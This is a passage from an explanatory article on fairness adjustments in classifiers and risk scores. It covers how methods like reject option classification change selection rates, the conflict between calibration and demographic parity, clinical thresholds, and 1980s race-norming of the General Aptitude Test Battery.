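| Unadjusted | 24.7% | 51.8% | 41.6% | 95.4% | 58.5% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.5% | 49.0% | 100% | 96.7% | 69.7% |
| Disparate impact remover | 17.4% | 61.7% | 58.6% | 96.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 58.0% | 30.3% | 96.5% | 66.2% |
| Meta fair classifier | 17.8% | 69.6% | 20.3% | 28.9% | 67.7% |
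| Reject option classification | 39.3% | 52.8% | 39.5% | 71.1% | 49.2% |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 15.1% | 54.5% | 45.0% | 96.1% | 59.5% |
| Threshold optimisation | 16.7% | 56.9% | 39.6% | 97.9% | 60.5% |

On the Adult dataset, learned fair representations and threshold optimisation both left a gap of half a percentage point between the selection rates of women and men. Threshold optimisation was modestly more accurate, at 79.3% compared with 76.6%, but it also selected more than 30 times as many people.

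The accuracy and the overall selection rate $r$ together reveal what kind of mistakes a method makes. If $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of people whom the method selects correctly is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy}+r+\pi-1)$$

If the share of people with high incomes is the same in the test data as in Adult as a whole (23.9%), reject option classification selected 393 of every 1,000 people, of whom about 180 had high incomes and 213 didn't. It was 72.8% accurate, whereas refusing everybody would have been 76.1% accurate. Learned fair representations selected 5 of every 1,000, nearly all correctly, and missed about 234 people with high incomes.

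None of the seven methods moved the selection rate in the same direction on all five datasets. The calculations for the lender would suggest this, since the direction depended on where the old cut-off fell on each group's scores.

The direction of the changes under reject option classification also fits the method's objective. Because the AIF360 version maximises balanced accuracy, its cut-off should be low on Adult and high on Law Admission, where 89% of students pass. The method raised the selection rate by 14.6 points on Adult and lowered it by 24.3 points on Law Admission. On the other three datasets, where the base rate is close to 50%, it moved the rate by at most 9.3 points. The two large changes therefore probably result more from maximising balanced accuracy than from treating the groups equally.

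An adjustment can have a large effect even when the overall selection rate barely changes. On COMPAS, learned fair representations lowered the overall rate from an unadjusted 51.8% to 49.0%, but widened the gap between the groups from 38 percentage points to 87.

A few of the published figures can't be right, or at least can't mean what their labels suggest:

- For learned fair representations on Dutch Census, the table gives an equal opportunity gap of −31.5 points. A method that selects everyone has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so the gap must be zero. (One possible explanation is that the column really contains differences in precision, the share of selected people who turn out positive. When a method selects everyone, that difference equals the gap in base rates.)
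- The same method has an accuracy of 47.6% on Dutch Census. For a method that selects everyone, accuracy equals the base rate, but the paper lists the base rate as 52.4%. The two numbers add up to 100%, so the listed figure is probably the share of people in less prestigious occupations.
- On Law Admission, the meta fair classifier has an AUC of 0.122. Goethals and colleagues take this as a sign of how random the effects of these methods can be. But the unadjusted model has an AUC of 0.882, and reversing the adjusted scores would give 0.878, so swapped labels seem a likelier cause.

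The problems on Dutch Census don't affect the selection rates, which depend only on the predictions. The problem on Law Admission does affect them, and without that entry the adjusted rates on that dataset range from 71.1% to 97.9%.

Goethals and colleagues did not tune any of the methods, and say they aimed to expose side effects, not to find the best method. They also assume that the labels in the data are correct, which matters for accuracy and AUC but not for selection rates. Their table gives single figures without error bars, which matters most for the Student Performance dataset. Its selection rates are all consistent with a test set of 195 pupils, in which case the rise from 58.5% to 59.5% means two more pupils were selected.

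### Reordering within groups

If an adjustment only moved people across the cut-off, a deployer could restore the old selection rate by moving the cut-off back. But the training-time methods also changed the order of people within each group. Goethals and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same people:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Identical rankings give $\tau = 1$, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1. Without ties, the share of pairs that changed order is $(1-\tau)/2$.

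On Adult, the results within each group were:

| Method | Tau among women | Tau among men |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.726 | 0.761 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Meta fair classifier | 0.640 | 0.663 |

The disparate impact remover preserves the order of people within each group on every input, but it still reversed about one in eight pairs. A model that combines several altered inputs can rank people differently even if each input keeps its order. On Dutch Census, the same method hardly changed the ranking, with a tau of 0.991 in both groups.

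Retraining the unadjusted network from a different random starting point would also cause some reordering. These figures don't account for that, so they probably overstate the effect of the fairness methods. But random starting points can't explain the result for learned fair representations, whose ordering had almost no relation to the original order within either group.

Across the whole Adult population, that method's tau was 0.318. There was almost no agreement within the groups, so the agreement must come from pairs of one woman and one man. The scores therefore still largely separated women from men, although the method should remove that information. The overall AUC of 0.62 also suggests this, because the order within each group was close to random. A deployer who lowered the cut-off to select more people could easily bring the parity gap back.

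The post-hoc methods leave the scores alone, so their tau is 1, although that figure overlooks the random flips in equalised odds post-processing.

### Methods tuned to match each other

Default settings could account for much of the spread in selection rates, and few organisations would deploy a model that selects 0.5% of people. Krco and colleagues addressed this by tuning the methods, where possible, until they reached similar accuracy and similar fairness. They then compared each adjusted model with the original by asking five questions, a procedure they call FRAME:

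1. How many people got a different prediction?
2. How many of the changes were for the better, and how many for the worse?
3. What share of people does the adjusted model accept?
4. Which people did the adjustment affect?
5. Is the model still unfair to some subgroups?

An outside auditor could answer these questions using only both models' predictions on a validation set, without seeing how either model works.

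On the Adult dataset, learned fair representations and reject option classification had similar accuracy (81.7% and 82.3%) and similar ratios of the lower group selection rate to the higher one (93% and 90%). But learned fair representations accepted nearly twice as many people. It accepted 17.4% of men and 17.9% of women, while reject option classification accepted 9.3% and 8.8%. Adversarial debiasing was in between, at about 14% for each group.

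Exponentiated gradient reduction repeatedly retrains a model to correct violations of a fairness constraint, then randomises among the resulting models. It reached only 77.0% accuracy on Adult, so the matching was imperfect. Still, the comparison shows that tuning for accuracy and fairness doesn't determine how many people a model accepts.

The methods also differed a lot in how many predictions they changed and whom they affected. On the Adult dataset, threshold optimisation changed 8.6% of predictions on average, and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.9%. More than 37% of the second method's changes did nothing to bring the groups' selection rates together, because they accepted men or refused women. On every dataset, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them.

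Randomness accounts for some of that low overlap. Across ten training runs on Adult, learned fair representations changed an average of 11.7% of predictions per run, but only 2.4% of people were affected in every run. For exponentiated gradient reduction, that share was 0.06%, so an overlap that includes this method could hardly be large. Krco and colleagues could distinguish quite well between the women affected by two different methods, but the distinguishing features changed whenever they retrained the methods.

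The adjusted models came close to selecting women and men at equal rates overall. The rates were most unequal among people younger than 26, where the lower rate was usually less than half the higher one.

Three of the datasets, Adult, Dutch Census and COMPAS, also appear in *Reranking Individuals*, so it is possible to compare the selection rates with default settings to those from the tuned methods in FRAME:

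| Method | Adult, default | Adult, FRAME | Dutch Census, default | Dutch Census, FRAME | COMPAS, default | COMPAS, FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 24.7% | about 22% | 41.6% | between 30% and 65% | 51.8% | between 40% and 74% |
| Learned fair representations | 0.5% | about 18% | 100% | about 43% | 49.0% | 55% to 60% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | about 14% | 30.3% | 37% to 38% | 58.0% | 57% to 61% |
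| Reject option classification | 39.3% | about 9% | 39.5% | about 30% | 52.8% | 40% to 42% |

(Krco and colleagues report rates by group. The overall rate must lie between the two group rates, and about a third of the people in Adult are women.)

The extreme results for learned fair representations seem to come from the default settings, because they disappeared with tuning. Reject option classification is more puzzling, because it raised the selection rate on Adult with default settings and more than halved it in FRAME, even though the unadjusted models selected similar numbers of people.

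The most likely explanation is that the two studies ran different algorithms under the same name. Krco and colleagues list no library for this method, only a confidence threshold of 0.86 on Adult, so they probably wrote their own version. The textbook version with $\theta=0.86$ would accept every woman who scores above 0.14, which should raise women's acceptance rate. In FRAME that rate was 8.77% both before and after the adjustment, while men's fell from 27.9% to 9.3%. Their version apparently rejects men who score below 0.86 and accepts no additional women, which is levelling down. The AIF360 version flips labels in both directions, and its cut-off on Adult is probably low.

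The disadvantaged group's rate also stayed exactly the same on Dutch Census and COMPAS. Credit, a dataset about payment defaults, doesn't fit this explanation, because both groups' rates fell by at least three points. But the paper reports that the method changed only 0.4% of predictions on Credit, which is too few to cause that fall, so the Credit figures are hard to rely on.

Some researchers have started to consider the resources needed when a fairness method raises the overall selection rate. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) observes that fairness methods for tabular data often help the disadvantaged group but significantly harm the privileged one. It tests two alternatives that leave the privileged group's predictions unchanged. One applies an existing method only to the disadvantaged group, and the other selects the same percentage of the disadvantaged group as of the privileged one.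 The paper compares the overall selection rates of these approaches to check whether they require many more resources. This comparison matters because raising one group's selection rate without lowering the other's always increases the total number selected.

### Simulated loan applications

Simulation lets researchers control how biased the data is, which they can't do with a real dataset. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan applicants from a privileged group A and a protected group B. Members of A tend to be wealthier and are more likely to have a job, a car and a house. The simulation also multiplies each applicant's qualification score by $1+\beta$ in group A and $1-\beta$ in group B. Varying $\beta$ from 0 to 0.6 and group A's intended share of the population from 50% to 80% gives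 16 scenarios.

The classifiers learn from the resulting loan decisions, so they learn the bias as well. One of the adjusted classifiers uses exponentiated gradient reduction with a demographic parity constraint. The paper gives approval rates by group, from which the overall rate follows:

| Scenario | Classifier | Group A approved | Group B approved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 60% of people, $\beta=0.5$ | Unadjusted | 63.5% | 4.3% | 41% |
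| | Parity constraint | 68.7% | 76.8% | 72% |
| A is 50% of people, $\beta=0.6$ | Unadjusted | 71.8% | 3.7% | 38% |
| | Parity constraint | 8.7% | 24.0% | 16% |

(Each group's accuracy, recall and precision imply the same approval rates, so the columns do contain what their labels suggest. The overall rates for $\beta=0.6$ assume groups of equal size.)

The same constraint raised the overall rate by about 30 points in one scenario and lowered it by more than 20 in the other. It raised the rate by roughly 15 to 30 points in seven of the eight scenarios in which group A makes up 50% or 60% of the population. The 16% overall rate in one scenario may be partly due to chance, since exponentiated gradient reduction is random and FRAME found it very unstable between runs.

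Inácio and colleagues ranked the classifiers with a score that combines the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. The parity-constrained classifier ranked first in all 16 scenarios, including one where the constraint cut group A's approval rate from 72% to 9%. In that scenario, qualified applicants had a 77% chance of approval in group B and a 12% chance in group A. The unadjusted classifier favoured qualified applicants in group A by about as much, and its parity gap was much larger, so it scored worse.

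Counting how many of the extra loans were mistakes requires accurate labels. With $\beta=0.5$ and the parity constraint, only 7.6% of the approved applicants in group B were labelled as qualified. But the simulation had halved that group's scores before it decided who was qualified, so the labels understate how many of these applicants merited a loan. Goethals and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the labels are correct.

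### Language models that screen job candidates

The experiments above adjust conventional classifiers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead changed the internal activations of language models, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They gave the models the same résumé with names and pronouns suggesting different races and sexes, and asked whether the candidate should get an interview. All prompts included instructions against bias.

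With simple prompts, the models selected candidates from each group at almost equal rates. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, the models selected Black candidates at higher rates than White candidates, and women at higher rates than men, by up to 12 percentage points.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks first found the directions in the activations that distinguish texts about different groups. For each activation vector $v$, they then computed

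$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

where $d$ is race or gender, $u_d$ is the direction for that attribute and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. After this edit, every text has the same neutral value along both directions. The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points, typically below 1.

The share of candidates whom each model accepted, averaged over all groups, changed as follows:

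| Model | Simple prompts, before | Simple prompts, after | Realistic prompts, before | Realistic prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 85.5% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 94.9% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 94.6% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 84.9% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks write that the changes with realistic prompts mainly come from correcting bias. That could be true for Mistral, which had a racial gap of 11 points. Lowering the acceptance rate of Black candidates to that of White candidates would reduce the average by about 5.5 points, and removing the gender gap could account for the rest of the fall.

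Raising everyone to the level of the most favoured candidates is a less plausible explanation for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if this model had gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, that would add only about 12 points to the average. The edit therefore probably made the model more lenient towards everybody. This could have happened because the midpoints came from a synthetic dataset of short scenarios. If most real résumés lie on one side of a midpoint, the edit shifts them all in the same direction. Gemma-3 12B's general abilities also declined the most, with its score on a broad knowledge test falling from 73.2% to 69.5%.

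An employer who tested the edit only with simple prompts would expect it to change the acceptance rate by less than two points. When the prompt describes a real company, the same edit to the same model changes the rate by 13.5 points.

Prompt instructions also affect the acceptance rate, and not very predictably. When Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, it rejected almost everyone. They had to soften the instruction to get an acceptance rate of 39%. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely.

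### Ratios without rates

Some recent measurements are ratios, which don't show whether each group's selection rate rose or fell. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a tool that flags individual decisions as biased and changes each one to the outcome it would have had without the bias. On Adult, correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio between the sexes' selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449. On COMPAS, the ratio rose from 0.645 to 0.703.

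The change on Adult could mean that the tool selected nearly six times as many women and the same number of men, or the same number of women and 83% fewer men.

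## Why an adjusted score no longer means the same thing

A method that gives two groups the same distribution of scores can't keep those scores calibrated within both groups if the groups repay at different rates. The repayment rate among applicants who score 0.7 then depends on their group.

### The conflict between calibration and parity

Suppose that a model's scores are calibrated within each group. Averaging over everyone in group $g$ gives

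$$E[S\mid G=g]=E\big[P(Y=1\mid S,\,G=g)\mid G=g\big]=P(Y=1\mid G=g)=\pi_g$$

so each group's average score equals its base rate. Now suppose that the scores also have the same distribution in both groups. The two averages are then equal, so $\pi_A=\pi_B$. Calibration within groups and equal score distributions can therefore both hold only when the base rates are equal.

The invented lender's base rates are 62% for group A and 46% for group B. If both groups have an average score of 0.556, the overall base rate, group A's scores are 6.4 points too low on average and group B's are 9.6 points too high. A different shared average would change how the error is split between the groups, but the total would still be at least 16 points. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how well the model predicts.

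*Decision-Centric Fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) calls demographic parity and calibration fundamentally incompatible unless base rates are equal. This is right if parity means equal score distributions. But researchers also use the term for equal shares of positive predicted labels, and *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines it both ways. Parity of predicted labels can leave the scores calibrated. If the lender approves 60% of each group by using a cut-off of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, half of the applicants with a score of 0.5 in each group still repay.

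Calibrated scores can even produce parity with a single cut-off. Imagine that the lender's model merged its score bands until each group had only two:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 360 | 288 |
| A | 0.35 | 240 | 84 |
| B | 0.63 | 240 | 152 |
| B | 0.20 | 160 | 32 |

These scores are calibrated within each group, and with a cut-off of 0.6 the lender approves 60% of both groups. But the lender has lost information, because the 0.63 band in group B mixes people with a 90% chance of repaying and people with a 50% chance. Moving the cut-off can also make the approval rates unequal. At 0.7, the lender would approve 60% of group A and nobody in group B.

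Equalised odds leads to a similar conflict when it applies to whole score distributions. It then requires repayers to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and defaulters too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with score $s$ repays are

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)}{P(Y=0\mid S=s,\,G=g)}=\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}\cdot\frac{f(s\mid Y=1)}{f(s\mid Y=0)}$$

where $f$ is the density of scores among people with a given outcome. The last factor is the same for both groups, so the odds differ wherever the base rates do. With the lender's base rates, a score that goes with 70% repayment in group A would go with only 55% in group B. The one exception is a model that predicts perfectly.

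### The same score in two markets

Suppose the lender adds 0.2 to every group B score, up to a maximum of 1. At its usual cut-off of 0.6, it now approves 60% of each group. These are the same 600 people it would approve by leaving the scores unchanged and using separate cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

After the adjustment, 180 people in group A and 120 people in group B have a score of 0.7. In group A, 70% of them repay, and in group B, 50% do, so 186 of the 300 repay, or 62%.

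Now suppose the lender uses the same adjusted model in a second market, with 200 applicants from group A and 800 from group B. Within each group, people are spread across the scores exactly as before and repay just as often. There are again 300 people with an adjusted score of 0.7, but 240 of them are in group B, and only 54% of the 300 repay. The other scores that both groups share change in the same way:

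| Adjusted score | Repay in group A | Repay in group B | Repay in first market | Repay in second market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 70% | 84% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 10% | 19% | 12% |

The unadjusted score of 0.7 means 70% in both groups, and therefore in both markets.

The adjusted scores also make forecasts less accurate. If the lender took them at face value, it would expect 116 defaults among its 600 borrowers in the first market but get 160. In the second market, it would expect 112 defaults among 600 borrowers but get 200.

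The lender can recalibrate by replacing each adjusted score with the repayment rate it observes for that score. If it does this for all applicants together, the correction holds only for the mix of groups in the data used to recalibrate. In the first market, 0.7 becomes 0.62 and the forecast of defaults is correct. In the second market, the same recalibrated scores would lead the lender to expect about 158 defaults instead of 200. Even in the first market, 0.62 is too low for group A and too high for group B.

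Recalibrating each group separately would work in both markets, but it would lower group B's scores by 0.2, restoring the lender's original scores and 30-point gap in approval rates.

Because the unadjusted scores are calibrated within each group, they stay calibrated when the mix of groups changes, but not when people with a given score start repaying more or less often. If a recession made everyone less likely to repay, for example, a score of 0.7 would be too high for both groups.

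### Cut-offs based on costs

The lender's cut-off of 0.6 is its break-even point. After the shift, the same cut-off admits group B applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender loses an average of 10 on each. Its profit falls from 9,200 to 8,000.

Separate cut-offs on the unadjusted scores would lead to the same loans and the same loss, but the lender could work out in advance that parity costs 1,200 and decide whether to accept it. If the lender trusts the adjusted scores, it will think the extra loans are profitable.

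Medical researchers measure this kind of cost with net benefit, which weighs correct positive decisions against incorrect ones. In the version that Pfohl and colleagues use for fixed costs, it is

$$\text{NB}=P(\hat{Y}=1,\,Y=1)-P(\hat{Y}=1,\,Y=0)\,\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

where $p^*$ is the break-even probability. For the lender, $p^*$ is 0.6, so each default cancels out 1.5 repaid loans. Net benefit falls from 0.38 − 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.23 to 0.44 − 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.20. (Multiplying by 1,000 applicants and a profit of 40 per repaid loan gives the 9,200 and 8,000 again.)

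When scores are miscalibrated, the best cut-off is no longer $p^*$ but the score at which the actual probability equals $p^*$. Write $c_g(s)$ for the share of people in group $g$ with score $s$ whose outcome is positive. The best cut-off is then

$$t_g=c_g^{-1}(p^*)$$

The corrected cut-off is still 0.6 for group A, but it is 0.8 for group B's adjusted scores. Using 0.8 would lower group B's approval rate to 30% again, so a lender that corrects its cut-offs for the miscalibration also undoes the fairness adjustment.

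A lender that can't see applicants' groups has to treat everyone with the same score alike. In the first market, lending to the 300 people with an adjusted score of 0.7 earns 600. In the second, it loses 1,800, so the lender would do better to refuse them all, including the members of group A with a 70% chance of repaying. The best cut-off therefore differs between the two markets even though the costs are the same.

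### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often can't choose the cut-off, because a clinical guideline sets it. US guidelines on preventing heart disease use a patient's risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. They recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, when this risk exceeds 7.5%, and high-intensity treatment when it exceeds 20%. *The Meaning of Thresholds* (Foryciarz et al., 2021) describes 7.5% as the risk above which the net benefit of treatment is positive. This cut-off therefore only makes sense for scores that are close to the actual risk.

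*The Meaning of Thresholds* is a supplement to a study that tested whether fairness adjustments preserve this property. The researchers pooled six long-running US studies with 25,619 participants and trained models to predict ten-year risk. In one version, they penalised differences in error rates between Black women, white women, Black men and white men at the two guideline thresholds. In another, they recalibrated the ordinary model separately for each group. They then estimated how far the actual risk at each threshold was from the score. In terms of actual risk, their estimates for the whole population are:

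| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the penalised model, a doctor who followed the guideline would start considering statins at a risk of about 4%, but patients wouldn't reach the high-intensity threshold until their risk was about 44%. The 95% interval for the second figure is wide, from 33% to 54%, but even the low end is far above 20%. AUC, which doesn't measure calibration, barely changed, at 0.822 compared with 0.827 for the unadjusted model.

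The penalty brought the error rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Recalibrating by group made some differences in error rates larger and didn't always improve calibration. For Black men, the actual risk at a score of 20% went from about 17% before recalibration to 27% after, probably because few people in the recalibration data had such high scores.

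Pfohl and colleagues, an overlapping team, ran a similar experiment on US insurance records, penalising violations of equalised odds with increasing strength and measuring net benefit. A weak penalty did no harm and improved calibration a little, because the unadjusted model slightly overestimated risk. A strong penalty pushed everyone's score towards the average risk, which overstated the risk of healthier patients and understated that of sicker ones. Net benefit fell in all five racial and ethnic groups.

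Most of that loss came from applying the guideline thresholds to miscalibrated scores, which is the lender's problem with the 0.8 cut-off in real data. Less of it came from the model ranking patients worse. When Pfohl and colleagues moved each group's threshold to the score that matched the intended risk, they recovered most of the lost benefit, but the groups' error rates then differed at least as much as under the unadjusted model. Even after this correction, no penalised model gave any group more net benefit than the unadjusted one.

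These experiments penalised differences in error rates, not selection rates, so they are only indirect evidence about demographic parity. They also cover only one medical decision. The proof for parity doesn't rely on them, but they show that the miscalibration can be large enough to change who gets treated.

Leaving out an input for the sake of fairness can make a score mean different things for different groups, just as adding 0.2 to it can. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey. Earlier research suggests that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. When the model ignored race and ethnicity, Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1.15% had an actual risk close to 2%, while White patients with an estimated risk of 1.9% had an actual risk of 1.3%. At the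 1.5% threshold, this model would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit from screening, and it would screen about 9% of White patients even though they could expect to be worse off for it.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also looked at equal screening rates with calibrated scores. A single threshold of 1.5% would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients, or about 85% of all patients. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group requires a threshold of roughly 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. The number of people screened and the meaning of the scores stay the same, but some screening shifts away from the group at higher risk. An Asian patient with a 2% risk goes unscreened, while a White patient with a 1.2% risk gets a test that probably isn't worthwhile.

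More recent work judges fairness by benefit instead of error rates. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, with special attention to the group that benefits least. A hospital that can't treat everyone above the clinically best threshold has to use a higher one. The paper suggests that the hospital could keep the threshold closer to the clinical optimum for the most underserved groups. Such group-specific cut-offs can leave the risk scores unchanged.

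Many hospitals may not know whether their scores mean the same thing for all patients. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, many clinical algorithms lack rigorous testing across diverse patient populations.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

In the 1980s, the US government reported adjusted scores to employers on a large scale. State employment offices gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery, which tested cognitive, perceptual and physical skills, and referred the highest scorers to employers. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. If the offices had ranked people by raw score, they would have referred few members of either group.

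The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, therefore introduced within-group scoring, which converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) gives an example for one family of skilled jobs, where a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. In the simplest case, this is equivalent to adding a constant to every minority applicant's score, like the 0.2 in the lending example.

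Employers received the percentile and a description of the scoring method, but not the applicant's group or the conversion tables. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report by a National Research Council committee, points out two likely mistakes. Employers could assume that applicants with the same reported score had done equally well on the test, although a 70 for another family of jobs could mean a raw score of 283 for a Black applicant or 327 for a white one. They could also assume that applicants with the same reported score would do equally well at work.

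The committee also worried that some applicants might claim minority status at the employment office but not at the workplace. An employer would then mistake a percentile among Black test takers for one among white test takers.

Applicants were also misinformed. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile magazine article, quotes a handout that said a score of 50 meant doing better than 49% of test takers nationwide, without mentioning race. The committee was more sympathetic to the policy, but it also called not telling applicants about the separate norm groups "deceptive".

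Like pooled recalibration, the adjustment had the weakness of depending on a particular population. The Employment Service calculated its percentiles from national samples of workers, but the gap between the groups varied from job to job. Across the 72 jobs the committee examined, the median gap was 0.85 standard deviations, with a quarter of the jobs below 0.65 and another quarter above 1.10. The committee calculated that if employers used the adjusted scores to accept half of the non-minority workers in each job, they would accept 55% of the minority workers in the median job, so national percentiles didn't guarantee equal selection rates in any particular job.

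Despite these problems, the committee recommended that the offices keep using adjusted scores to decide whom to refer. The test predicted job performance only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.3, so many people who would have done well failed it. This happened more often in groups with lower average scores. In one study of carpenters, half of the good Black workers would have failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white workers.

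What the committee wanted to change was the information that employers received. In the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, it proposed reporting two numbers for each applicant. One was the within-group percentile, with the group named. The other was an "expectancy score", the probability that the applicant would be a better-than-average worker, calculated from the applicant's position among all test takers. The committee's illustration looked like this:

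| Within-group percentile | Expectancy, Black applicant | Expectancy, Hispanic applicant | Expectancy, other applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| 84 | 50% | 56% | 60% |

Under the existing system, an employer saw only the percentile in the first column. A reported 50 could correspond to a 40% or 50% chance of above-average performance, just as an adjusted credit score of 0.7 can correspond to 50% or 70% repayment. With both numbers, the offices could use the percentile to decide whom to refer, and employers could use the expectancy score to judge how well each person was likely to perform.

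The committee also suggested studying a plan to refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted ranking. White applicants would lose no referrals, but the total would rise. In the committee's example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six. This is a form of levelling up in which the employer does the extra work of considering more people.

By then, 40 states had introduced the system in at least one office, according to *The VG-GATB Program*, another chapter of the National Academies' report. Some employers told the committee they had believed the system would protect them from legal problems, and were shocked when the Department of Justice challenged it. Gottfredson doubts that many employers understood the scores even when someone explained them. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991, so the history is better evidence of how people misread adjusted scores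 than of how well the committee's two numbers would have worked.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Some researchers regard calibration as a fairness principle in its own right. *Designing equitable algorithms*, a later version of the paper on diabetes screening, argues that calibration makes a given score correspond to the same risk in every group. But calibration ties a score only to recorded outcomes, and if those records are biased, it is unclear why anyone should defer to them.

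The aptitude test's developers, for example, judged it mainly by supervisors' ratings of workers. The test predicted slightly higher ratings for Black workers than they received, but the committee was reluctant to put much weight on this, partly because the supervisors may have been biased. If they underrated Black workers, a score that predicted the ratings perfectly would underrate them too.

Suppose the lender's staff let late payers in group A catch up but record late payers in group B as defaulters, and that this lowers group B's recorded repayment rate by 20 percentage points at almost every score. Applicants in group B with a score of 0.5 would then repay 70% of the time if the staff treated them like applicants in group A. Adding 0.2 to their scores corrects for the difference in treatment. An adjusted score of 0.7 would mean a 70% chance of repayment in both groups and both markets,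 while the unadjusted score would be misleading.

So the objection can justify changing the scores, provided there is evidence of how large the error in the records is and whom it affects. Pfohl and colleagues, whose analysis assumes that outcomes are recorded equally accurately for every group, similarly recommend investigating how the error arises, then assessing fairness against a better measure of the outcome. The resulting score is still calibrated, but to that better measure.

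The objection doesn't justify an adjustment whose size is chosen to equalise selection rates. The lender chose 0.2 because it made approval rates equal at a cut-off of 0.6, and it would have chosen the same number if its records had been perfectly accurate. If the shift were correcting errors in the records, then about 65% of group B would really repay, more than the 62% in group A. That could be true, but equal approval rates are not evidence for it.

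Records can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. Members of group B might default more often because employers discriminate against them and pay them less. That could be a good reason to lend to more of them, or to offer them better terms. But changing a score from 0.5 to 0.7 doesn't change what people earn, so half of those who get a loan because of it would still default.

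## What happens when another organisation sets the cut-off

So far the invented lender has built its own model and chosen its own cut-off. In practice, different departments or companies often do these jobs, as when a bank buys a credit model from a software firm. Scantamburlo and colleagues call the two roles the prediction-modeler and the decision-maker (here, the developer and the deployer). They argue that only the score and the decision rule together can be fair or unfair, since a risk score for defendants, for example, harms nobody until a judge acts on it. A developer who calls a model fair is therefore assuming a particular decision rule, and the deployer may use a different one.

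The deployer's cut-off, capacity or population can differ from what the developer assumed. The cut-off depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Capacity is the number of people the deployer can select. The population is the people who apply, with their scores and outcomes.

### Why lenders use different cut-offs

Under the loan rule from the first section, a lender should approve an applicant whose repayment probability $p$ satisfies

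$$p>\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the profit on a repaid loan, $\beta$ the loss on a default and $\gamma$ the return on the best alternative use of the money. The developer supplies only $p$. The other three numbers belong to the deployer, and they can change whenever interest rates do. Here are three lenders that buy the same model:

| Lender | Profit on repayment | Loss on default | Return on alternative | Cut-off |
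|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original lender | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Same loans, better alternative | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Higher interest, some collateral | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |

The original lender expects to earn 10 from a loan to an applicant with a score of 0.7, so it approves the loan. The second lender would also earn 10, but it refuses because its alternative earns 20. The third lender expects to earn 30 and approves. All three lenders interpret the score in the same way and make the right decision.

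This is why Scantamburlo and colleagues consider a yes-or-no label of little use to a deployer. Suppose the developer delivers only labels, adjusted so that 60% of each group gets a "yes". The lender with a cut-off of 0.8 wants the 220 applicants with a score of 0.9, but it can't pick them out from the 600 labelled "yes". If it lends to 220 of the 600 at random, about 161 will repay instead of 198. It would earn about 2,930 on these loans, compared with 6,600 from lending to the 220 it wanted and 4,400 from investing the money elsewhere.

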